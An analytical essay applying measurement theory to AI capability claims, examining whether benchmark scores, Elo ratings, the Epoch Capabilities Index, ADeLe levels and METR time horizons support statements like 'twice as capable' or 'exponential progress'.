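Suppose evaluators can't join models but can rank the gaps between them, judging, for example, whether A's lead over B is larger than D's lead over E. If the gaps behave like distances along a line, evaluators can assign the models numbers whose differences match the ranking, and those numbers form an interval scale. The main requirement is that if the gap from A to B equals the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C equals the gap from E to F, then the gap from A to C equals the gap from D to F. Hölder worked out a theory of this kind as early as 1901. It didn't trouble Campbell's followers much, because two neighbouring gaps join into a longer one just as rods do.

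Averaging departs further from addition. Mixing gases isn't associative, but it satisfies a weaker condition called *bisymmetry*:

(x ∘ y) ∘ (u ∘ v) ~ (x ∘ u) ∘ (y ∘ v).

Mixing equal parts of gas at 20 and 40 degrees gives gas at 30 degrees, and mixing equal parts at 60 and 100 gives 80. Equal parts of those two mixtures give 55. If 20 is instead mixed with 60, and 40 with 100, the results are 40 and 70, which also mix to 55. In 1959 Johann Pfanzagl proved that operations of this kind can be represented as weighted averages. The zero and the unit can still be chosen freely, so the result is again an interval scale.

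*Conjoint measurement*, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, did the most to change minds. It needs only a ranking of things that vary in two respects. Suppose evaluators rank combinations of a model and a time limit by the quality of the work, and find that Medium with 1 minute ties with Small with 5, Medium with 5 ties with Small with 25, and Medium with 25 ties with Small with 125. The steps from 1 to 5, 5 to 25 and 25 to 125 minutes then count as equal because each offsets the same change of model, much as copies of one rod mark off equal lengths on a ruler. If Large with 1 minute ties with Small with 25, then swapping Small for Large is worth two of these steps. The steps must also be consistent with one another, a requirement called the *Thomsen condition*. For example, if Large with 10 minutes ties with Medium with 50, and Medium with 2 ties with Small with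 10, then Large with 2 must tie with Small with 50. When this condition and a few others hold, including an Archimedean condition, the models and time limits can be assigned numbers whose products put every combination in the right order. In this example, the numbers are 1, 5 and 25 for Small, Medium and Large, and the minutes themselves for the time limits.

One of those other conditions requires the better of two models to be better at every time limit. The coverage curves from before and after reinforcement learning violate the equivalent condition for numbers of attempts, because they crossed at 64 attempts.

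Even when all the conditions hold, the ranking doesn't determine the ratios. If multiplying 1, 5 and 25 by the minutes gives the right order, so does multiplying their squares, 1, 25 and 625, by the minutes squared. Medium is 5 times Small on the first scale and 25 times Small on the second, and any other positive power would also preserve the order. Scales of this type are called *log-interval*, because their logarithms form an interval scale. To get a single ratio, someone has to fix the exponent, for example by deciding to count ordinary minutes, so that "five times" means "needs a fifth of the time".

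Density gets its ratios by the same decision. Narens and Luce point out that ranking quantities of different substances by mass determines density only up to a power, and that physicists choose the power 1 by using ordinary volume. This is a good choice because volumes add in a way that fits the trade-off. If one litre of mercury weighs as much as 13.6 litres of water, two litres weigh as much as 27.2. But density's ratios then depend on volume, which does have a joining operation. The factoring condition for repeated attempts, which makes λ a number for the model times a number for the task, has the same form, and counting attempts fixes its exponent.

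An operation can also yield a ratio scale without being associative. Suppose that joining teams of strength x and y gave a team of strength

x + y + √(xy),

because the members help one another. With teams of strength 1, 1 and 4, joining the two weak teams first gives 10.46 in the end, and joining a weak team to the strong one first gives 10.65. But doubling the strength of every team doubles every result, so a change of unit does no harm, while adding a constant to every strength would spoil the formula. Narens and Luce describe a general test for this. In a wide class of such operations, the strengths form a ratio scale if joining n copies of x ∘ y gives the same result as joining n copies of x to n copies of y. "Twice as strong" no longer means "as strong as two copies", however, since two copies of a team are three times as strong as one.

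This result has limited use for AI because it removes only the requirement of associativity. Voting among models violates associativity, but it also violates positivity and monotonicity.

Physicists have also chosen not to use an available additive scale. In relativity, combining two speeds of half the speed of light gives 80% of the speed of light. Speeds would add on another scale, which places the speed of light at infinity, but physicists keep the usual scale so that speed remains distance divided by time.

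| Route | What it requires | What the numbers carry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered differences | A ranking of the gaps between objects | Differences |
| Averaging | Mixtures that satisfy bisymmetry | Differences |
| Trade-offs | A ranking of combinations of two factors | Ratios, up to an unknown power |
| Non-associative joining | Copies, and results that scale with their parts | Ratios |

### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

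Leaderboards that rely on head-to-head contests are the nearest thing AI has to a ratio scale without joining. On LMArena, for example, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into numbers is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

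s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The odds that A wins are then s(A) to s(B), so a model with twice the strength of its opponent wins two contests in three. Multiplying every strength by the same number changes no prediction, while adding a constant changes nearly all of them. If the formula is correct, the strengths therefore form a ratio scale. Elo ratings are the logarithms of these strengths, scaled so that a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points to its rating. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful.

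The formula predicts that if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1. Mixing easy and hard questions can make this prediction fail. Suppose half the questions are so easy that the votes are effectively coin tosses. The formula holds on the other, harder half, where A beats B at 9 to 1, B beats C at 9 to 1, and A beats C at 81 to 1. Over all the questions, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the formula predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%.

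Where the formula holds, the ratios are real, but they are ratios of winning odds, which depend on the contest. A player who wins two games in three has odds of 2 to 1 in a single game. The same player wins a best-of-three match 74% of the time, at odds of nearly 2.9 to 1, although neither player has become stronger. Similarly, a leaderboard with more careful judges might show a larger ratio between the same two models. The ratio is one of capability only if we define capability as the odds of winning this kind of contest.

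### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks involve questions rather than opponents, but one can treat a benchmark as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly. This is close to what the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Ho and colleagues fitted the logistic formula behind it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Statisticians call a curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success a *link function*.

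The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does dividing every C and D by a number and multiplying the slopes by the same number. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says single values are meaningless by themselves, so the ratio of those two numbers is meaningless too.

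Epoch does attach a meaning to differences on its scale, which it describes as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the link function. Under the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight-line link cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the two gains take the same amount.

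| Link function | Variance explained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 86.4% | 0.0098 |
| Straight line with cut-offs | 86.8% | 0.0095 |

The two links also did about equally well in cross-validation, so the scores give little reason to prefer either. The choice probably matters less than the example suggests, because the links differ most near 0% and 100%, and a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is often in the middle range of a harder one.

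A more basic ambiguity would survive even if everyone accepted the logistic curve. Let K = e^C and H = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + H^α),

which gives exactly the same predictions. When α is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent. It also has the same shape as the curve METR fits to success rates, with K in place of the time horizon and H in place of the task's length. The frontier's rise of about 0.55 units a year in C is growth of 73% a year in K. Progress is steady on one scale and exponential on the other, and no benchmark score can decide between them. The difference in C between two models corresponds to the ratio of their values of K, so comparisons between gaps come out the same on either scale.

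Evaluators can use conjoint measurement to test the spacing instead of assuming it. If they measured how often many models solve many tasks, the model-task pairs with equal success rates would show whether the gaps add up consistently, whatever the link function. Whole benchmarks can't serve as the tasks, because their slopes differ. Take two benchmarks of difficulty 0, with slopes of 1 and 6. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the first and 99.8% on the second, while a model with a capability of −1 scores 27% and 0.2%. The stronger model scores higher on the second benchmark and the weaker model scores higher on the first, so the two benchmarks have no common order of difficulty.

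*Messier* (2026) partially checks the index using results from individual tasks. It fits a Rasch model, in which all tasks have the same slope, and compares the resulting abilities with Epoch's values for 74 models. The rank correlation is 0.84, and it is about the same for programming and mathematics separately. This is decent support for the order of the models, but a rank correlation ignores the distances between them, and the Rasch model also assumes a logistic link.

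### Levels that claim to be ratios

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a set of scales that rates the amount of work in a task separately from its other demands. It has 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or above. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale.

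This measure of ability avoids a weakness of benchmark totals, which depend on how many questions the test has at each level. If someone repeated the level-5 science questions 500 times, Llama's average score would drop from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other AI systems take the test.

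Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as ratio scales, and would like to say that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They reason that psychologists can manage with interval scales because no human has zero ability, but that scales for AI need an absolute zero because a developer can reduce a system's compute to nothing. For the knowledge scales, they matched the levels roughly to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and noticed that about one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l. They then used this pattern as a rule of thumb for how fast the levels should rise on all the scales.

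By that rule, one person in 100 can answer a level-3 question and one in 100,000 can answer a level-6 question, so the second ability is a thousand times rarer. Both descriptions can be true if the level is a logarithm, as decibels are. A sound of 60 decibels has a thousand times the power of a sound of 30 decibels, but it doesn't have twice as much of anything in particular, because zero decibels is only an agreed reference point.

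Rarity suggests one way to make sense of doubling. If different questions were independent, the chance that a person answers two of them would be the product of the separate chances, so the logarithms would add, as they do for chained tasks. One person in 100 answers a level-3 question, so one in 10,000 would answer two, which corresponds to level 5 rather than level 6. The mismatch arises because the rule puts its zero, the point at which everyone succeeds, at level 1. Zhou and colleagues also give a stricter definition, based on how large a sample of people must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. This definition moves the zero close to level 0, so a level-6 question counts as about 2.2 level-3 questions. But ADeLe treats this kind of joining as Volume, which it keeps separate from its cognitive scales.

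Zhou and colleagues also interpret doubling to mean that a question at twice the level has half the log-odds of success. This conflicts with the logistic curves they fit, on which the log-odds are proportional to the ability minus the level. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, whereas half of 2.3 is 1.15. Adding 10 to every level and every ability would not change the difference between them, so the curves' predictions do not depend on the scale's absolute zero.

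They also appeal to the common practice of treating ordered categories as interval or ratio scales when there are at least five of them. This may be harmless for computing averages, but it can't make the fifth category five times the first. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues accept that the choice of scale for a hidden ability is arbitrary, and report that specialists disagree about whether every order-preserving change to such a scale is equally valid.

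### Justifying a scale by its predictions

Some philosophers would say that this criticism expects too much of a scale. On *model-based* accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, measuring means assigning values coherently to the parameters of a model of some process. A scale is then only as sound as its model, which is judged by its predictions, and no joining operation is required.

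Guild was hostile to psychologists' scales, but he defended the thermometer in a similar way. Temperature has no operation of addition, so physicists decide that equal increases in the volume of mercury count as equal increases in temperature. Guild held that this law needs no confirmation, because it defines the scale. Physicists then run experiments to find laws that connect temperature, so defined, with other things. The logistic curve defines the scale of the Epoch index, as the expansion of mercury defines the scale of temperature.

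Both AI scales have some success of this kind. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explains 81% of the variation on average. It also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. Zhou and colleagues used ADeLe's levels to predict whether a model would answer particular questions correctly. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, these predictions were better than those of methods that learned directly from the questions' text. Such results would be hard to explain if the numbers were arbitrary labels.

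But a successful prediction supports only the features of a scale that it uses. A decision tree predicts success by checking whether a demand is above or below some level. Relabelling levels 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would not change its predictions for questions at those levels, so their accuracy is evidence only for the order of the levels. Logistic curves also use the spacing between levels, but they don't depend on where zero is.

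Some laws in physics also depend on where a scale puts its zero. At constant pressure, the volume of a thin gas is proportional to its temperature in kelvins, so doubling the temperature doubles the volume, but this doesn't hold in Celsius. Ratios on a capability scale could become meaningful in the same way if the scale entered into a law that held for only one choice of zero and exponent, such as a rule that doubling a model's value on the scale halves the number of attempts it needs on any task.

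## What “twice as capable” can mean

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, lists the two models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 174 and 169. These four numbers yield at least five ratios.

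| Quantity | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio in Fable's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 41.3% | 20.8% | 1.99 |
| Odds of completing a project, p/(1 − p) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 2.68 |
| Scale for repeated attempts, −ln(1 − p) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Projects failed | 58.7% | 79.2% | 1.35 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | 169 | 1.03 |

If all the projects were equally hard, which they surely aren't, the ratio of 2.28 would mean that one attempt by Fable is worth 2.28 attempts by Astra. A reader could use the first row to call Fable twice as capable, or the last row to call it barely better.

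### Ratios that survive a change of scale

In measurement theory, a claim about a ratio is meaningful only if its truth doesn't change under any admissible transformation of its scale. For example, if one rope is twice as long as another in metres, it is also twice as long in feet.

The ratio of 1.03 fails this test because the index's zero is a convention. If Epoch AI had set the whole scale 150 points lower, Fable and Astra would score 24 and 19, a ratio of 1.26, on the same evidence. The five-point gap doesn't depend on where zero is set, provided one accepts the logistic curve behind the index. If five points still correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, Fable's time horizon is about twice Astra's, though its score is only 3% higher.

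The other four ratios are meaningful, because nobody can shift the zero of a count of projects, and the odds follow from the count. But the rule only removes claims that have no definite meaning, and the four ratios that remain range from 1.35 to 2.68. Calling any of them the ratio of the models' capabilities requires the further assumption that capability is proportional to that particular quantity. Fable would be 3.9 times as capable as Astra if capability were the square of the success rate, and 1.4 times as capable if it were the square root.

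The ratio differs on other tests. Anthropic lists percentage scores for both models on ten benchmarks, and Fable's scores are 1.03 to 2.18 times the other model's. Here are five of the ten.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 64.9% | 29.8% | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 20.8% | 1.99 | 1.35 |
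| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 74.2% | 57.2% | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 1.12 | 1.92 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 71.0% | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Counting successes makes Fable's lead over Astra look much larger on freelance projects than on operating a computer. Counting failures makes the lead look larger on operating a computer, because Fable fails at only about half as many of those tasks as Astra. Which count is more useful depends on what happens after a failure. A company that has to pay someone to clean up after each failure would care about the failures, and one that throws failed work away would care about the successes.

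A large ratio between two models' scores on one benchmark can also make very little difference to a user. Fable completes 1.9 times as many freelance projects as Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 21.3% of them. But Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable isn't appreciably better for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Suppose 95% of someone's tasks are easy enough that both models always succeed, and the other 5% are like the freelance projects. Fable then completes 97.1% of the tasks and Opus 96.1%, so Fable completes only 1.01 times as many.

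### What doubles in public claims

Public claims that AI has doubled usually refer to something more specific than capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling figure refers to the time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software tasks. A January note by METR (2026) on the method's limits puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

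The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that models now improve about tenfold a year on METR's test, up from about threefold before 2024. The quantity that grows tenfold is again the horizon. The same change can also be described as the horizon doubling about twice as often, since it doubles every 3.6 months at tenfold growth a year and every 7.6 months at threefold growth.

A doubled rate of progress doesn't make models twice as capable, just as a car that speeds up from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour hasn't gone twice as far. In November 2026, for example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The story rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential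 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

This claim requires a weaker scale than "twice as capable" does. A rate is a difference divided by a length of time, so an interval scale is enough. Epoch AI's list of record scores allows a rough comparison. The record rose from 150 to 162.5 between August 2025 and June 2026, or 1.2 points a month. It then rose to 174 by November, or 2.3 points a month, which is 1.8 times as fast. But the June score, for Claude Fable 5, could plausibly be from about 159 to 165, and at those two limits the second rate would be 3.1 or 1.2 times the first.

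How much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI is a separate question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR attributes probably more than half of the faster progress to AI doing research, but not all of it. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

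Developers sometimes make ratio claims that anyone can check. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that a fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. Tokens per second is a ratio scale, and a customer can test the figure with a stopwatch.

### When one step outweighs all the earlier ones

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has steps that stand for equal gains in capability, let alone ratios that stand for ratios of capability. Two links connect a score to a capability, one from the score to what the test measures and another from that to what people care about. Loose links are enough to rank people, so someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four. But calling the first person 50% better at mathematics would require something close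 to an exact law at both links. Times over 100 metres come close to meeting this requirement for sprinting, since a runner who takes twice as long is half as fast, but not for footballing ability, even though running speed helps in football.

Time horizons are the best candidate for an exception because minutes have a true zero. Lewis asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. METR's estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart. The 426-minute gain between them would then be a greater advance in AI than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which would amount to only 293 minutes.

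The figures are uncertain. At the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, the step from Opus 4.5 would be only 25 minutes. The step also depends on the required success rate. On the 80% horizon, Lewis puts it at about 40% of all the progress up to Opus 4.5, so the ratio between the two models is about 1.4 at that success rate, compared with 2.45 at the other.

METR's formula shows why these ratios can differ. As METR (2026) writes it in a note on modelling assumptions,

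80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the model's success curve. Two models have the same ratio at both success rates only if their curves are equally steep. The same note corrects a fitting error that had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which exaggerated the ratios between them.

Lewis's argument also applies beyond this pair. Going from n to 2n adds as much as going from zero to n, so each time a quantity doubles, it gains as much as in all earlier progress combined. By Lewis's reckoning, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also outweighs everything before it, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Multiplying the horizon by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change these comparisons, because the gaps keep the same proportions. Anyone who finds these conclusions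 absurd must reject the idea that capability rises in proportion to the horizon.

Lewis also notes that on METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in a model's total score goes with about one doubling of its horizon. The same runs therefore show fairly steady progress when charted by score but exponential growth when charted by horizon. Lewis suspects this is because of how people work. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a more able person needs some constant fraction of a less able person's time.

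If so, a task's length depends on who is doing it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Much of that gap must come from already knowing the code, and few people would say the engineers were ten times as capable.

### In defence of time horizons

Time horizons might measure economic value even if they don't measure intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do jobs twice as long could reasonably count as twice as useful.

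The evidence for this is weak so far. In its January note, METR mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often fails in more complicated ways. Suppose one agent needs help eight times during a project, for ten minutes each time, and a better agent needs help four times, for 18 minutes each time. Human labour falls from 80 minutes to 72, or 10%.

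Lewis adds that horizons grew from about one hour to about five over 2025 and early 2026, while the results of METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, though the speed-up comes with many caveats. Productivity therefore rose roughly 1.5-fold while horizons rose fivefold.

Another defence is that our intuitions mislead us. Hearing and sight respond roughly to the logarithm of the intensity of sound or light, so a doubling feels like a modest step. Perhaps people sense capability the same way, and Opus 4.6 was more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5 without seeming so.

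Lewis concedes that this could be right but points out that a child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then have improved by many orders of magnitude. The distance between an average physicist and Einstein could therefore be enormous too, and a model could be a hundred times as capable as the average expert but still far below the best. Defenders of horizons can accept this, but it makes "a hundred times as capable" a much less impressive claim than it sounds.

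Another reason to prefer logarithms, unrelated to perception, is that large tasks consist of smaller ones. If a book has ten chapters, a chapter ten sections and a section ten paragraphs, each level takes ten times as long to write as the one below it. Moving from sections to chapters is a step of one level, and so is moving from chapters to books. On this view, level is the natural measure of how hard the work is, and it rises with the logarithm of the time the work takes.

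The dispute depends on whether shared judgments about the size of capability gaps count as evidence. Nearly everyone would agree that AI advanced more between the first computers and 2025 than in the ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If "capability" has its ordinary meaning, that judgment seems to me decisive against treating capability as proportional to the horizon, the length of software task a model can do. Someone who defines capability as the horizon may ignore the judgment, but should then use the word "horizon" instead of "capability".

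### What to report instead

The simplest remedy is to name the quantity that doubled. "Fable completes twice as many of the index's freelance projects as Astra" is barely longer than "Fable is twice as capable", and readers know what to check. But it doesn't describe the model's overall capability, since the same claim about reading charts would be false.

One could instead name a quantity defined by people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rebuild the levels of ADeLe, the set of scales for what tasks demand. They set a question's level to

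L = −log p,

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and the base of the logarithm can differ between capabilities. With base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. Changing the base multiplies all the levels by the same number, so the ratio survives. "Twice the level" then has a definite meaning, that the success rate is squared.

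The older rule of thumb, as Romero and colleagues write it, adds half a level to everything. It puts the same two questions at 2.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 1.8, so the new definition of zero changes the ratio. But these are ratios of rarity among people, and a skill can be rare because few people bother to learn it. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the people who took existing tests.

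#### Money and hours

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. Dollars add, they have a true zero, and people already care about them. They also reflect differences in value between projects, which a count of projects ignores. If Fable completed two $100 projects and Astra one $300 project, Fable would have completed twice as many projects but earned two thirds as much.

However, money measures what a capability is worth in a particular market. Once a cheap model can do a job well, the price of that job falls, and every model that can do it earns less without becoming less capable. A model's price doesn't indicate its capability either. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 but completes 2.3 times as many freelance projects.

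Measuring tasks in hours of labour avoids swings in price, but Cotra wonders whether hours stay meaningful for very long tasks. Most year-long software projects are collections of jobs that each take a few weeks. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep going on a project of any size, given good enough records. A small improvement would then raise its time horizon from two working weeks to infinity, and the ratio of its horizon to an earlier model's would be meaningless. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly into such jobs might itself take two months.

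A colleague of Cotra's has proposed timing a large team instead of one person, which would also change the ratios between task lengths. Suppose building a shop's website takes one person twelve months and a team two months, while tracking down an obscure fault takes a month however many people help. The website then takes twelve times as long as the fault for one person, but only twice as long for a team.

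#### Order alone

Developers can also claim only that one model is more capable than another, without saying by how much. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its most capable model for technical work, and when it launched Fable 5, it said that model's capabilities exceeded those of any model it had made generally available. Such claims remain true if the capability scores are changed in any way that keeps them in the same order.

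Even the order of two models can depend on how they are scored. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a fixed list of criteria, but Opus leads by 1800 to 1785 in Elo ratings. Order also isn't enough to settle the questions that forecasters and governments ask most, such as whether progress is speeding up. Lewis suggests that people can go slightly beyond order by ranking gaps by size. For example, they can agree that the United States is far closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Such rankings can be used to build an interval scale only if they are consistent, and nobody has checked this for AI models.

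### How temperature got its ratios

The most ambitious remedy is to wait for a theory. Early thermometers had many of the same problems as today's AI benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils, so each works only over a limited range. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points also disagree slightly in between, and no one could tell which liquid expanded evenly without already having a correct thermometer.

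Thermodynamics provided a way out in the nineteenth century. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. For a perfectly efficient engine, the ratio of heat taken in to heat released depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this to define temperature so that

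T(hot) / T(cold) = heat taken in / heat released.

An ideal engine running between boiling and freezing water takes in 1.37 units of heat for each unit it releases, so boiling water is 1.37 times as hot as freezing water. Amounts of heat can be added together, and a law that holds for every substance lets us derive temperature ratios from heat ratios.

An equivalent law for AI would have to give the same ratio between two models regardless of the tasks or training methods used to compare them. Lewis raises the possibility that effective compute could serve the same purpose as the ideal engine. The evidence on training methods is discouraging, because the ratio between two models' effective compute changed with the type of network used as the reference.

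Lewis has other reasons for doubt. Thermometers with different liquids gave nearly the same temperatures, whereas the Epoch index and the time horizon produce curves with different overall shapes. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and people design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the instruments change along with what they measure. On the other hand, researchers can copy models, reset them, and deliberately remove parts of them.

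Romero and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from the same history. They regard temperature as an invented construct and see no objection in principle to agreeing on reference points for cognitive abilities. Agreement can fix a zero and a unit, but the law about engines made ratios of temperature independent of the thermometer, and people can't create such a law by agreement.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a research programme to build the missing foundations of AI measurement. The programme would define what evaluators can observe about AI systems, state which changes of scale preserve the meaning of those observations, and find out which conditions the comparison "at least as capable as" satisfies. Proving that some attribute can't have a proper scale would count as a useful result. The programme doesn't yet include a scale of capability.

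### Claims of exponential progress

Like "twice as capable", the claim "AI is improving exponentially" needs to specify a quantity. The claim is well supported for time horizons. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better than the others. The doubling time is also the same whether horizons are measured in minutes or hours.

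It doesn't survive a change in how capability relates to the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months.

| If capability is proportional to | Then it |
|---|---|
| the square of the horizon | doubles every 3.5 months |
| the horizon | doubles every 7 months |
| the square root of the horizon | doubles every 14 months |
| the logarithm of the horizon | rises by equal steps and has no fixed doubling time |

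All four versions rank the models in the same order. The first three are exponential and the fourth is a straight line, so the data can't show whether capability itself grows exponentially.

Claims about acceleration depend almost as much on the choice of scale. Suppose the Epoch index rises by 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, so that progress on the index doubles in speed. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a horizon of one hour grows to 8 hours in the first year and 512 in the second. The gains are 7 hours and 504 hours, so progress measured in hours is 72 times as fast in the second year. Had the index kept rising by 15 points a year, the gains would have been 7 hours and 56 hours, an eightfold acceleration in hours even though the index rose at a constant rate.

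Some apparent accelerations may also come from the tests. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, but cautioned that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Lewis proposes that the tests exaggerate the change because small gains per step compound over a long task. Raising each step's success rate from 98% to 99% adds one percentage point on a test of single steps, but 24 points on a test of 50-step tasks. Harder benchmarks became common just as models that reason at length appeared in 2024, and METR's suite also switches from short tasks to longer ones. If the fitted curves don't fully account for the change in task length, steady progress would look faster after the switch. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and training on checkable tasks remains a good explanation for the acceleration.

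Forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's January note cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which each doubling of the horizon can be easier or harder than the last. Changing that one assumption moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting when a model will pass a fixed mark, such as completing 80% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. That date is the same whether they plot the success rate, its odds or its logarithm.
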